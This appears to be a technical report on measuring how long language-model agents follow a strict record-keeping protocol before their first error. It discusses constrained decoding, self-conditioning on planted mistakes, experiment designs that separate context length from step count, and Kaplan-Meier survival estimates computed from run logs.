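The last column is closest to the ledger's requirement, since one wrong field makes the whole record a violation. GPT-5.4 had the highest validity of any model on text, at 99.9%, but only 48.6% of its records were entirely right.

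The scoring is harsh. It gives no credit for "United States" where the reference has "American", or for a correct list in the wrong order. A well-written protocol could avoid both problems by prescribing spelling and order. The models tested are also no longer the strongest available. The newest are of the generation of GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and Singh and colleagues switched reasoning off wherever the provider allowed it, so current agents may well do better. Even so, a high rate of valid JSON is poor evidence that the values are right.

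### How constrained decoding works

Constrained decoding prevents format errors while the model is writing, by blocking every token that would break a given grammar or schema. It works like this:

1. Before generation, the software compiles the schema into a state machine, a map of which characters may follow which.
2. At each step the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, as usual.
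3. The software looks up its current place in the map and sets the probability of every token that cannot legally come next to zero.
4. It scales the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1, and picks a token from them.
5. It moves to the new place in the map and repeats the process until the record is complete and the model stops.

Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, write the rule as

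p′(x_t | x_<t) ∝ p(x_t | x_<t) × 1[x_t is valid],

where x_t is the next token, x_<t is everything before it, and the last factor is 1 for a permitted token and 0 for any other.

Suppose the agent has to record a payment of 85 as -85 and has just written `"amount": `. The model gives a 50% probability to a minus sign, 40% to a quotation mark, which would begin a text value, and 10% to the digit 8, which would omit the minus sign. The schema requires a number, so the software blocks the quotation mark, and the probability of the minus sign rises to 83%. The chance of a schema error at this point falls from 40% to zero, but the chance of a wrong value rises from 10% to 17%.

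The masking also checks only the next token. For example, a model might begin with token A 60% of the time and token B 40% of the time, both legal. After A, only 1% of what the model would naturally write fits the grammar, while after B everything does. If one let the model write freely and kept only the valid outputs, about 1.5% would begin with A. Token-by-token masking instead begins with A 60% of the time and then forces the model into continuations to which it assigns very low probability. Researchers have proposed sampling methods that correct this distortion, but the exact correction takes too much computation to be practical.

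### What the constraint guarantees

If the constrained decoding software supports every feature of the schema and the output finishes, the output will parse and fit the schema, which covers the two lower levels. *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (Chavan, 2026) tested five small models on 14 tasks with two constraint systems. Every constrained output was valid, compared with between 79% and 100% of outputs without a constraint.

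A fixed schema can't guarantee that the agent's output is legal in the current state, because it doesn't take earlier records into account. The operator can partly fix this by writing a new schema at every step. Before record 3, the schema could require the number to be exactly 3, and before a chess move it could list the legal moves. This prevents a whole class of violations, but it also changes what the experiment measures. If the operator's program supplies the number, the agent no longer has to keep count, and if the program also supplied the balance, there would be little left to test.

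A valid record can also contain the wrong values. Ray (2026), in *The Constraint Tax*, asked a model with 1.5 billion parameters to turn requests for meetings into calendar entries. When the prompt only described the format, all 200 outputs were valid and 91.5% were right. When the format was enforced, all were still valid but only 48% were right, and nearly all of the failures had the wrong duration. In one case, a request for a 30-minute meeting became a valid entry for 180 minutes.

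The constraint can also remove actions that the agent needs. Li, Zhang and Lv (2026), in *Constraint Tax in Open-Weight LLMs*, noticed that an agent in a production system stopped calling its tools whenever they enforced a JSON schema. The model's tool calls began with a special tag that the JSON grammar did not allow, so the agent could not make a call even when the task required one. It still produced answers that fit the schema, without looking anything up, so a checker that tested only the schema would have recorded a long run with no violations. Li and colleagues restored the tool calls by letting the model use its tools first and applying the schema only to the final answer.

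Finally, nothing forces the output to end. When Ruiz and colleagues tried enforcing JSON, their model sometimes wrote newlines until it reached the token limit. JSON allows any amount of blank space between its elements, so the newlines were legal and the software did not block them. The team gave up on the constraint. A checker should score such an output according to where the newlines fall. If they come after the closing brace, the record still parses, but if they come before it, the record is unfinished and a parser will reject it.

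Commercial services do not always reach 100% valid output either. Singh and colleagues switched on schema enforcement for three models on the audio records. The share of valid output rose from 86.0% to 95.6% for one Gemini model and from 77.3% to 86.9% for another, but fell from 86.9% to 80.8% for GPT-5.4, which they do not explain. An operator should therefore keep checking the format after switching enforcement on.

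### Whether it makes the answers worse

Researchers disagree about whether constrained decoding harms accuracy, and the published figures look contradictory at first.

Ray's main experiment, on three models below 3 billion parameters, showed the best-known drawback of enforcing a schema. Validity rose from 61.5% to 100%, but the share of right answers fell from 19.7% to 11.0%. In Chavan's experiment on small models, constraints instead raised accuracy for every model except the one that was already perfect. Llama 3.2 1B, for example, rose from 77% to 99% with one of the two constraint systems.

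Part of the conflict comes from how each study scores malformed output. Ray's 19.7% includes right answers inside JSON that no program could read. If only outputs that are both usable and right are counted, the figures are 12.0% without enforcement and 11.0% with it, and most of the harm from enforcement disappears. This second count is the relevant one for a rigid protocol, because an unreadable record is a violation whatever it contains. The difference in scoring doesn't explain Ray's calendar result, though, because every output there was valid in both conditions.

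The constraint's effect also depends on the kind of task. Many of the failures Chavan found were prices written as text, and the constraint made the model write the same prices as numbers. Ray's tasks included arithmetic, and the enforced format kept the model from working anything out before answering. Chavan also found that the smallest model made only one of two required function calls, with or without the constraint. The constraint could not prevent this because the schema allowed a single call.

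Studies also disagree about whether asking for a format or enforcing it does more harm. Lee and colleagues measured the two effects separately, using six open models on mathematics, science and logic problems. Asking for a format lowered scores by 3.9 percentage points on average, and enforcing it lowered them by another 1.6. Verma ran a similar comparison on school mathematics and found nearly the reverse. Asking for JSON slightly helped two of three models, while enforcing it lowered scores by 1.2 points for one model, 4.4 for another and 25.3 for Llama 3.1 8B. Different models and grammars may explain the disagreement, and Verma recommends testing the model one intends to use. Three newer closed models that Lee and colleagues tested lost little or nothing when asked for a format, although one of them did badly when the provider enforced formats other than JSON.

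Lee (2026), in *Repair, Not Improvement*, shows that simply comparing results with and without a constraint can hide two large, opposing effects. The task was to choose one of ten tools, or to refuse if none was suitable. Such a constraint limits the permitted answers and also makes the model stop after one line. For the smallest model, working in Korean, stopping early lowered the share of correct refusals by 20.0 points and limiting the answers raised it by 19.5, for a net drop of half a point. In English, limiting the answers raised the same model's rate of choosing the right tool from 16.5% to 43.0%, but lowered its correct refusals from 59.0% to 35.5%. An agent under this constraint therefore looks more capable on steps that need a tool but does worse on steps where no tool is suitable.

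For the ledger, it is probably safest to let the agent write notes and do its sums freely, and to constrain only the record. Lee and colleagues found that separating the reasoning from the formatting recovered most of the lost accuracy. Any survival figure should come with a note of whether a constraint was on. With a constraint on, format violations should nearly vanish, and almost all the remaining risk is in the state and the values.

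### Why single outputs do not settle step 500

A benchmark of separate outputs starts each item afresh, so in survival analysis terms it estimates h(1), the hazard at the first step. S(500), the probability of surviving 500 steps, depends on the hazards at all 500 steps. The benchmark also has no state to check, because no earlier records exist for a new one to contradict.

Even if the hazard never changed, a near-perfect score would not be enough, because small error rates compound over 500 steps. If a model makes no errors on a test of n independent items, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at the usual 95% confidence. For 5,000 items that is 0.06%, so survival at step 500 could be as low as 74%. For a benchmark the size of LLMStructBench, with 995 items, it could be as low as 22%.

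There is little reason to assume the hazard stays constant. By step 500 the agent's context holds 499 earlier records, including any mistakes, and the instructions are a long way back. In Sinha and colleagues' running-sum experiments, per-step accuracy fell as the run went on.

Hoang's travel agent shows that accuracy can depend heavily on what the protocol requires the model to do at each step. In one version, the model received a table of flights and retyped the relevant rows every time the user asked for a change. In the other, a program kept the table and the model only chose the filters. The retyping version got 45.7% of turns entirely right and the other version 92.3%. (Hoang's company runs the second version as its product.) When Hoang varied only the length of the table, the retyping version's accuracy fell from 83% at five rows to 6% at 100, while the number of turns so far had no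 detectable effect. Errors also clustered in the retyping version, which got 72% of turns wrong after a wrong turn and 31% after a right one, partly because it went on to filter its own faulty table.

Those conversations averaged fewer than five scored turns each, so they can't be used to estimate the hazard at step 500. But they are relevant to how the rules should be written. If a ledger protocol required the agent to reprint the whole ledger after every transaction, the output at step 500 would be 500 records long. Requiring only the new record keeps the output the same length throughout.

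## Designing episodes that separate step count, context and earlier mistakes

Lengthening a ledger from 50 records to 500 changes more than the number of steps. By the end, the agent has about ten times as much text in its context. If it has been making mistakes, the context also contains more of them for it to imitate. The records may also have become harder, for example because the balance has grown from three digits to five. When violations become more frequent late in long episodes, any of these changes could be the reason, and the remedies differ. Trimming the context may help if the amount of text is the problem, but it won't help an agent that can't add five-digit numbers.

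Harder content is the easiest confound to overlook, because benchmark designers often lengthen a task by complicating it. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, introduce HORIZON, a benchmark that measures a task's length as the fewest actions a perfect agent would need. This definition is sensible because an agent that tries one easy action fifty times isn't doing a long task. But to make tasks longer, they insert sub-tasks such as permission checks, or merge several tasks into one so that the agent must track several goals. The longer tasks are therefore also more complicated, and a drop in success could come from the added length or the added complexity.

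One partial remedy is to compare runs with similar amounts of context. *ProgramDistill* (2026), a benchmark built from interactive web apps, sets tasks in which repairs depend on each other. Between depths 1 and 8, the mean score of nine models fell from 83.4% to 23.1%, while the median prompt grew from 47,500 tokens to 107,500. Scores still tended to fall with depth among runs with prompts of similar length, so context length doesn't explain the whole decline. This comparison doesn't show whether the deeper tasks were harder because they had more repairs or because the repairs were harder to combine.

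The difficulty can also change without the designer intending it. Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, ran a 400-step ledger task on Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. Each record had a code, and the model had to flag any code it had already seen. The hazard for this part of the task rose from about 0.2% per step before step 200 to 1.1% after it. Some codes came back after 150 or 300 steps, and those repeats could only occur late. For codes that came back after 5 or 40 steps, the model missed 7 of 120 before step 200 and 4 of 100 after it, so it had not become worse at the same job. The extra errors were missed distant repeats and new codes wrongly flagged as old (1 before step 200 and 39 after).

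### One comparison for each cause

To find out why an agent does worse after 100 records, an evaluator can use an ordinary program to write the earlier records in the agent's format. She can then place them in the context as though the agent had written them and test the agent on the same five transactions every time.

| What comes before the five test records | Compare with | What the difference measures |
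|---|---|---|
| 5 correct records | | (baseline) |
| 5 correct records and irrelevant text as long as 95 records | the baseline | more text |
| 100 correct records | the row with irrelevant text | more steps |
| 100 records, 10 of them wrong | 100 correct records | earlier mistakes |
| 5 correct records, but the test amounts have more digits | the baseline | harder content |

The opening balance has to differ between these conditions so that the balance just before the test is the same in all of them. Otherwise, longer histories would usually lead to larger sums and so to harder content again.

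If the last planted record has a wrong balance, the agent can either continue from it or restore the true one. The strict ledger rule, which recomputes everything from the opening balance, accepts only the true balance, while the lenient rule accepts only the continuation. A history that ends on a correct balance is a cleaner test of whether old mistakes cause new ones, because both rules then require the same answer.

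This design uses less compute because the agent writes five records instead of 105. But the history is artificial. An agent's real mistakes may cluster, or take forms that a program wouldn't produce, so the evaluator should still run some full-length episodes.

### The running-sum task

Sinha and colleagues ran the best-known experiment of this kind. Their prompt contains a dictionary of 100 common five-letter words, each with a whole number between -99 and 99. On every turn the program names one or more words, and the model must add their values to a running total and give the new total between two answer tags. If the first turn names "alarm" (88) and "coach" (-31), the correct answer is 57. The model doesn't need to plan or use outside knowledge, because the program tells it which words to add and the prompt gives their values, so any failure is a failure to carry out simple instructions.

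They report two measures. Task accuracy at turn t is the share of runs with no mistakes through turn t, which is the survival function S(t) when each turn counts as a step. Turn accuracy follows the lenient rule and is the share of runs in which the total changes by the right amount on turn t.

In the main experiment, seven open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters received one word per turn and had to answer without writing out any reasoning. All except the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn, but the best model, Qwen3-32B, still made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. Larger models lasted considerably longer than smaller ones, although a one-turn test would barely have distinguished them.

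The models performed almost perfectly over long runs when they only had to look up a word or only had to add two numbers. Accuracy declined slowly when they kept a running total of numbers supplied directly, and faster when they also had to look the numbers up. For the same total number of additions, accuracy could also depend on how many came in each turn, but there was no consistent pattern across models. Qwen3-32B did worse with many small turns, while Gemma3 12B did worst with turns of intermediate size.

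### Histories with planted mistakes

Turn accuracy fell during a run, and Sinha and colleagues tested whether the growing context or the model's own mistakes caused the decline. They replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones in the same format, made a chosen share of them wrong, and measured turn accuracy at turn 100.

Even with an entirely correct history, the smaller models did worse at turn 100 than at turn 1. Sinha and colleagues attribute this to the longer context. Harder arithmetic could explain some of the drop, since the sum of 100 random values is typically several hundred away from zero, while the first total has at most two digits. When the researchers increased the share of wrong answers in the history, accuracy at turn 100 fell further. Context length and turn number were unchanged, so the wrong answers must have caused the additional drop. They call this tendency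 to err more when the context contains the model's own earlier errors self-conditioning.

Larger models also got worse as the planted error rate rose, including Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, which all have more than 200 billion parameters and were nearly perfect at turn 100 after a correct history. This may be because language models learn to produce likely continuations of text, and a page of wrong sums is likely to continue with another wrong sum. A model that predicts text better would pick up that pattern at least as well.

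Self-conditioning can make turn accuracy fall even if the hazard, the chance of an error at a step when there have been none before, is constant. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of an error at each step while it has made no earlier errors, and a 5% chance once it has made any. By step 100, 63% of its episodes contain an earlier error, so its overall error rate at that step is 3.5%, compared with 1% at the start. Accuracy plotted against step number would fall, but the survival curve, which shows the share of episodes still free of errors, would have the usual shape for a constant hazard.

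With thinking switched on, however, the Qwen3 models were about as accurate at turn 100 after an entirely wrong history as after a correct one. Thinking models are trained by reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, to write out reasoning before they answer, and the surrounding software then removes that reasoning from the history. Sinha and colleagues offer two explanations without choosing between them. The training may have led the models to produce correct answers instead of likely ones, or earlier turns may have influenced the models less because the reasoning was missing. They read the models' reasoning and found that it did not refer back to earlier answers.

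Gemma3 models continued to self-condition when asked to think step by step, though this test is harder to interpret because the experimenters had to invent faulty reasoning to match the faulty answers. Asking the Gemma3 models to recheck their previous total before each turn helped early on, but the extra text filled their context sooner.

In these experiments, models also imitated histories that contained no errors. When earlier turns showed only answers, the models stopped writing out their reasoning after a few turns, even though they were instructed to show it. Stripping a ledger agent's notes from its history to save space could cause the same problem. The agent would stop making notes and start getting its sums wrong, even though its earlier records were all correct.

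Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, altered histories differently and used a newer model, GPT-5.2. They took 150 real chat conversations and had a second model look for replies that wrongly carried something over from earlier replies, such as a setting from a previous piece of code. It flagged 104 of 729 replies. They then replaced the earlier replies with irrelevant text of the same length and generated the answer again. None of the 96 flagged replies in the three main categories still had the error. This is good evidence that the amount of text alone did not cause the errors. The drop to zero is less surprising than it looks, though, because the model no longer had the earlier code to carry anything over from. Some of the flagged replies might also have lost the error on a second attempt with the original history.

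### Long sums in one turn, and sums in the wrong place

Sinha and colleagues also measured how many words a model could add up in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. Without written reasoning, none of the models they tested managed more than six, including very large ones. With it, these were the results for leading models in 2025:

| Model | Additions in one turn |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 |
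| Claude Sonnet 4 | 432 |
| Grok 4 | 384 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 |

All four are now well behind the best models. The figures also don't measure how many steps a model can follow a protocol for. If only the final total is checked, 2,176 additions count as a single step, and a slip that the model corrects in its reasoning goes unrecorded. An agent that must submit a record after every addition has 2,176 chances to break a rule.

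In an appendix, Sinha and colleagues report that around 10% of samples broke the answer format, either by omitting the tags or by putting something other than a whole number between them. They describe this rate as low, which is fair for their purpose of showing that most errors were errors of execution, but it would be disastrous for a rigid protocol.

Qwen3-8B did worse than the rest because it got around the ban on reasoning by writing the whole sum between the tags, as in "39 + 51 = 90", instead of the total alone. Sinha and colleagues counted these answers as errors, although the arithmetic may be correct and a parser that took the last number would accept them. The model broke the format because it needed to write out its working and the format allowed only the total. With thinking enabled, such failures became negligible. Another model's format failures rose to 100% late in its runs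 because its context window had filled up.

### Three ways of presenting the same steps

Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, tried to separate steps from context by presenting the same operations in different ways. The study covers nine models and 10,664 runs. Six are open models with 1.2 to 671 billion parameters, and the other three are GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Most of the nine date from 2024.

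In three of the four tasks, the agent receives a sequence of operations and must report the result at the end. It keeps the balances of several accounts, follows the value of one variable among distractors, or applies a series of edits to a short string. Mittal gave the agents between 2 and 32 operations under three regimes:

- Natural: one operation per turn, with the full history in the context.
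- Compressed: one operation per turn, with only recent history and a carried-over state.
- Padded: all the operations in a single message.

Success fell as the number of operations grew in all three regimes. Each doubling multiplied the odds of success by 0.64 in the natural regime, 0.50 in the compressed regime and 0.67 in the padded regime. (Mittal gives these as slopes of -0.44, -0.69 and -0.40 on a logarithmic scale.) An agent that succeeds 80% of the time with two operations would succeed about 41% of the time with 32 in the natural regime, where it has its full history, and 20% in the compressed regime, where the history is shortened. Success in the padded regime started lower, but its rate of decline did not differ significantly from that in the natural regime.

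Mittal's design doesn't quite support the conclusion that the number of steps, not the length of the context, drives the decline. Despite its name, the padded regime adds no filler, so no condition increases the amount of text while holding the number of steps fixed. The case against context length therefore rests on the compressed regime, which shortens the text but also removes information.

The fourth task comes closer to real tool use. The agent follows a hidden chain, inspecting one node at a time to learn where the next one is, so every step is the same kind and the agent can't plan its route in advance. Qwen2.5-72B succeeded every time with two or four hops, 87% of the time with eight, and 13% with 16. No model did better than 33% at 16 hops. The published table shows one model at 0% and another at 20% with only two hops, although Mittal writes that every model started nearly perfect.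 All the percentages in that table are multiples of one fifteenth, which suggests about 15 runs each, so single entries are quite uncertain.

In the longer runs, mean per-step accuracy fell from 0.58 in the first third to 0.44 in the last. Mittal takes this as a sign that the hazard, the chance of a first error at each step, rises during a run. But Mittal also found that agents rarely recovered from an error, and if a wrong balance stays wrong, accuracy falls during the run even when the hazard is constant.

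In 21% of runs, the agent produced at least one action that the software could not parse. The share was higher in longer runs, which would be expected even if the risk per step were constant. Mittal left out three other small models because they could not keep to the response format. That makes sense in a study of multi-step reasoning, but it removes the agents most likely to violate a protocol, so including them would have raised the 21%.

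### Why a shorter context helped in one study and hurt in the other

Sinha and colleagues also tried giving Gemma3 12B only its most recent turns, and the fewer turns it was given, the longer it lasted. Mittal found the opposite and warns against cutting the context to save money.

The obvious explanation is that the tasks need different amounts of earlier information. A task is Markovian if the current state contains everything the next step requires. The running sum is Markovian because the model needs only the dictionary, the last total and the new word. Dropping older turns therefore loses no information the model needs, and it removes mistakes the model might imitate. Sinha and colleagues note that their remedy depends on this property.

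Only some of Mittal's tasks are Markovian. Editing a string is, because the agent needs only the current string. Keeping several accounts is not, unless the agent writes down every balance at every step. If it last used an account 20 operations ago and the history covers only the last few, it has the balance only if the carried-over state includes it. The same applies to a variable whose value last changed long ago.

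If this explanation is right, compression should do the most damage in the tasks with accounts and variables, and little or none in the string task. Mittal reports the slopes only for the three tasks together, but the raw runs are public, so anyone could check. Until someone does, another explanation remains possible: an agent that can see the full list of operations can start again from the beginning when it loses track. Sinha's models could not have used the old turns this way, because they had to answer at once and couldn't add more than a few numbers without writing anything down.

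Other evidence suggests that the content of the context matters more than its length. Huang and colleagues found that models often answered as well or better when one-sentence summaries replaced their earlier replies, but considerably worse when the whole history was removed. About 36% of the later messages in the conversations made sense without the earlier ones, which helps explain why so much of the history was unnecessary.

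Serval ran a more direct test, on the part of the ledger task in which the model numbers its records. Without any interference, Qwen3-8B never got the number wrong in 8,000 steps. Serval then inserted a block of irrelevant text before each message and, in some runs, one more line after it:

| Added before each message | Runs with a numbering error in 200 steps |
|---|---|
| Irrelevant block | 15 of 20 |
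| Irrelevant block and the exact number of the last record | 0 of 20 |
| Irrelevant block and a neutral line of the same length | 19 of 20 |

The blocks did not accumulate in the history, and they made the prompt only about 14% longer at step 100. In a related test, a shorter block did more harm than a longer one. So added text can disrupt an agent even when the number of steps is fixed, but counting tokens wouldn't have predicted how much.

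For a ledger agent, this suggests trimming old records while restating the current balance before each transaction. Serval's program supplied the correct number from outside. If a program also supplies the balance, the test becomes much easier because the agent no longer has to track it, but an agent that restates the balance itself may get it wrong.

Trimming also has a drawback when the history contains error messages. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026), a study of small models that repeat a tool call that has just failed, notes that clearing the failed attempt from the context also discards the diagnosis. A sensible compromise to test would be to remove the faulty call but keep the explanation of the error.

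### Mistakes that persist and mistakes that breed

A long run of violations in a log may come from a single earlier mistake. Serval changed one number in the model's history, at about step 100, to a value that was ten too high. In all 20 runs the model kept counting from the wrong number and never corrected itself. When the program stated the right number before every later message, the model returned to the correct count within two steps in all 20 runs. A single reminder was less reliable. In five of 15 runs that had gone wrong, the model never wrote a correct number again after the reminder.

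Under the strict rule, the model violated the protocol at every step after the change, but under the lenient rule it made no further mistakes. An evaluator with only strict verdicts could easily mistake one persistent error for a hundred new ones. Self-conditioning is an increase in new errors, so the lenient rule is better for detecting it.

Serval also looked for a rising hazard without any influence from earlier mistakes, by counting each run only up to its first error of any kind. The hazard for duplicate codes still rose after step 200, from 3 errors in 2,682 steps to 5 in 385, but that is too few errors to support a firm conclusion. The method works on ordinary logs and needs no artificial histories, but few runs are left by the late steps.

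### Table size and turn count

Hoang's study of a travel agent shows how an experiment's design can rule out the number of turns as a cause of falling accuracy. When the model had to retype a table of flights on every turn, its accuracy collapsed as the table grew. In the study's main set of conversations, though, table size was correlated with turn position. Hoang separated the two with a Latin square, in which tables of roughly 10, 70 and 180 rows each appeared equally often at the beginning, middle and end of a conversation, with the same requests each time.

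At the first position, the model got 92% of the small tables right, 33% of the medium ones and none of the large ones. Position had no detectable effect overall. However, accuracy on small tables fell from 92% at the first position to 58% at the last when large tables came before them, so the accumulated context may have had a mild separate effect.

A control condition also supports this. Some conversations contained both a table of 194 rows and a fixed table of 16 rows. Where the model had failed completely on the large table, it still got nine out of ten turns right on the small one. Models also broke down at different table sizes. GPT-4o-mini broke down at under 10 rows and Gemini 2.5 Flash at between 50 and 100, while Gemini 2.5 Pro was still right half the time at 198.

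Hoang's data also show why a correlation between errors isn't enough to establish self-conditioning. The retyping agent failed on 72% of turns after a failed turn and 31% after a correct one, but differences in table size alone could produce almost the same pattern. Suppose half of the conversations have large tables, with an 80% failure rate on every turn, and half have small ones, with a 20% rate, and no turn influences any other. The agent would then fail on 68% of turns after a failure and 32% after a success, because most failures occur in conversations with large tables.

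Some errors carried over from earlier turns. When Hoang traced the wrong values, up to 30% of the failures were consistent with the model filtering its own earlier faulty table instead of the original, and the rest were new errors. To measure how much an earlier error affects later turns, the evaluator has to change the history while leaving the table unchanged, as in the experiments with planted mistakes.

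### What newer models have shown so far

Nobody appears to have published an altered-history experiment on the leading models of late 2026. The resistance that Sinha and colleagues saw in thinking models gives some reason for optimism, but they tested it on only one family of open models and one task. The existing evidence on newer systems is about long runs in general.

Pai and Xian (2026), in *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, had the open model gpt-oss-120b compute MD5, a standard checksum, through 196 tool calls. Each call depends on the ones before it, and the model has to copy four long numbers from one to the next. The model returned the correct checksum in more than half of the runs that finished. To get through 196 calls half the time, a model needs a success rate of about 99.6% per call. The task suits this kind of research because its rounds are all similar and don't get harder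 toward the end.

*CTXAgent* (Busch, Tacke and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a protocol test on current models. It tested seven models, including Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6.1 Sol, in long working sessions with two standing rules, such as ending every reply with a given reference line. A program checked every reply. In sessions of 101 to 115 turns, every model except Muse Wonder followed the rules in more than 99% of replies. Muse Wonder followed them in about 80%.

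Each model did these sessions twice, once with tools for trimming its own context and once without. Without the tools, the context grew to between 230,000 and 430,000 tokens, while the models that trimmed most actively stayed mostly below 100,000. Compliance was above 99% either way for the six better models, so a very long context no longer seems to do much harm, at least for simple format rules. But we can't tell from this figure how many sessions were free of violations. If each reply had an independent 99% chance of complying, only about a third of 110-reply sessions would have no violations.

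The same models did worse in a set of harder sessions, where five of them followed the rules in 80% to 99% of replies, even though these sessions had only 35 or 36 turns. The number of turns can't explain the drop, but the harder sessions included difficult programming tasks in which a single turn could take up to 100 tool calls, so difficulty and the amount of work per turn changed together. Both kinds of session also included simple recall questions. Comparing compliance on those replies alone would show whether hard work earlier in a session reduces compliance later, or whether compliance drops only during the difficult tasks.

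## Estimating survival from run logs

An evaluator can estimate S(t) from run logs, provided they record which episode each verdict belongs to.

### One row per episode

A raw log has one line per step. For survival analysis, the evaluator condenses it to one row per episode, with the last step observed, whether that step was a violation, and what ended the observation. Suppose an agent keeps 20 ledgers, with a limit of 100 steps each:

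| Episode | Last step observed | Violation | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | yes | format |
| 2 | 12 | yes | format |
| 3 | 12 | yes | wrong balance |
| 4 | 20 | no | outage |
| 5 | 30 | yes | wrong balance |
| 6 | 47 | yes | wrong balance |
| 7 | 60 | no | outage |
| 8 | 80 | yes | wrong balance |
| 9 to 20 | 100 | no | step limit |

If an episode had a violation, its row ends at the first step the checker rejected, even if the agent kept writing records. Otherwise, the row ends at the last step the checker accepted. For example, if the connection drops while the agent is writing record 21, the row ends at step 20. Suresh and colleagues warn that counting partly observed intervals as survived can bias the estimated hazard downward, especially when censoring is heavy.

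The cause of a run's ending is easy to record during the run but hard to reconstruct later. In a study of failed multi-agent systems, Wang and colleagues scanned 58 runs from a public collection and found that 26 had ended when the model provider's content filter blocked a request. In 25 of those, the surrounding software then printed a final answer that no agent had given. The collection's labels attributed 21 of these 25 failures to an agent that hadn't made the blocked request.

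### The Kaplan-Meier estimate by hand

Kaplan and Meier (1958), in *Nonparametric Estimation from Incomplete Observations*, showed how to estimate S(t) from rows like these without assuming anything about the shape of the curve. The survival estimate is the usual product of (1 − hazard). Each hazard is the number of first violations at a step divided by the number of episodes at risk, meaning those still clean and under observation. Steps without a violation contribute a factor of 1, so only five steps matter here:

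| Step | Episodes at risk | Violations | Share that pass | Estimated S(t) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | 1 | 19/20 | 0.950 |
| 12 | 19 | 2 | 17/19 | 0.850 |
| 30 | 16 | 1 | 15/16 | 0.797 |
| 47 | 15 | 1 | 14/15 | 0.744 |
| 80 | 13 | 1 | 12/13 | 0.687 |

After step 12, 17 episodes are still clean, but only 16 are at risk at step 30 because an outage ended one at step 20. If an outage and a violation have the same step number, Kaplan and Meier count the violation first. The interrupted episode therefore still counts as at risk at that step, which is right because the checker accepted its record.

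The encyclopedia entry *Kaplan–Meier Estimator* describes an equivalent calculation that shows more clearly how outages are treated. Each episode starts with a weight of 1/20. When an outage ends an episode, its weight is split equally among the remaining clean episodes. The 16 episodes left after step 20 count for 0.0531 each instead of 0.05, and the 13 left after step 60 count for 0.0572 each. Twelve of those reach step 100, so the survival estimate is 12 × 0.0572 = 0.687. The method thus assumes that the interrupted episodes would have fared like the others still running at the time.

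The obvious shortcuts for handling the two interrupted runs give different survival estimates. Dropping them leaves 12 clean runs out of 18, or 0.667. Counting them as failures gives 12 out of 20, or 0.60, and counting them as clean gives 14 out of 20, or 0.70.

Those differences are modest because only two runs were interrupted. Kaplan and Meier give an example where the shortcut causes a much larger error. A laboratory tests 100 items for two years, and 70 fail in the first year and 15 in the second. It tests another 1,000 items for one year, and 750 fail. Dropping the 250 that were still working when their test ended leaves 15 two-year survivors among 850 items, or 1.8%. The Kaplan-Meier estimate multiplies the share that pass the first year (280 out of 1,100) by the share that pass the second (15 out of 30) to get 12.7%. An evaluator who pools some 200-step episodes with many 100-step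 ones could make the same mistake.

If a program fills in the first 100 records and the agent takes over at step 101, the episode can also be included, but it counts as at risk only from that step. Such runs can be used to estimate S(200)/S(100), the chance of getting through the next hundred steps after a clean first hundred.

### The median and the restricted mean

The median of T is the 50% horizon. The example's curve never falls below 0.687, so the evaluator can conclude only that the median was not reached by step 100. The 80% horizon is 30 steps, where the estimate falls to 0.797.

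A mean is harder to get because nobody knows when the clean episodes would have failed. The usual substitute is the restricted mean survival time, the average of T when every value above a chosen limit counts as the limit. It equals the area under the survival curve up to that limit. With a limit of 100, the area is

(1 × 5) + (0.950 × 7) + (0.850 × 18) + (0.797 × 17) + (0.744 × 33) + (0.687 × 20) = 78.8 steps.

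The figure includes the step with the violation, so the average number of clean steps is slightly lower, at 78.5. Averaging the "last step observed" column gives 73.3, because this treats the outages as violations. Averaging only the six episodes with violations gives 31.

The restricted mean depends on the limit. With a limit of 50 it would be 42.7 steps for the same agent, so two agents' restricted means are comparable only if they are calculated with the same limit. Kaplan and Meier also advise reporting the survival estimate at the limit alongside the restricted mean.

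### What the pooled error rate loses

The checker evaluated 1,466 steps across the 20 episodes, counting each episode up to and including any first violation. It rejected six, a pooled rate of 0.41% per step. If the hazard is constant, survival to step 100 is (1 − 6/1,466)^100, or 0.664, which is close to the Kaplan-Meier estimate of 0.687.

The agreement is much worse at earlier steps. Three of the six violations occurred by step 12, so the Kaplan-Meier estimate of the share of episodes still clean at that point is 85%, while the pooled rate predicts 95%. An operator who used the pooled rate for 12-record ledgers would expect one bad ledger in 20, whereas the Kaplan-Meier estimate implies three.

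The pooled rate also makes it easy to extrapolate beyond the data. It implies a 50% horizon of 169 steps, although no episode went past 100. The Kaplan-Meier curve gives no estimate beyond the last observed step.

### Regression on agent-steps

Both estimates are special cases of a discrete-time hazard model. To fit one, the evaluator expands the data again, to one row for every step at which an episode was at risk. Episode 1 becomes five rows, with a 0 for each of the four clean steps and a 1 for the violation. Episode 4 becomes 20 rows of zeros. The full table has 1,466 rows and six ones. A logistic regression, the standard model for yes-or-no outcomes, then estimates

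log(h(t) / (1 − h(t))) = α_t + βx,

where α_t sets the baseline risk at step t, x is something that might affect the risk, and β is the size of its effect.

The 100 steps of one episode can be treated as 100 separate observations, and Suresh and colleagues explain why. The probability of an episode's whole history is the product of (1 − h) for each clean step and h for the violation, if there is one. A series of independent trials has the same formula, so ordinary logistic regression software gives the right estimates. As with the survival product, the steps needn't be independent.

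With no x and a single α for all steps, the model returns the pooled rate, 6/1,466. With a separate α for every step, it returns the Kaplan-Meier curve. Most useful models lie in between, because a separate α for each of 100 steps is far too many for six violations. For example, the evaluator could use one α for the first 20 steps and another for the rest:

| Model | S(20) | S(50) | S(100) |
|---|---|---|---|
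| One hazard for all steps | 0.921 | 0.815 | 0.664 |
| One hazard for steps 1 to 20, another for 21 to 100 | 0.849 | 0.782 | 0.682 |
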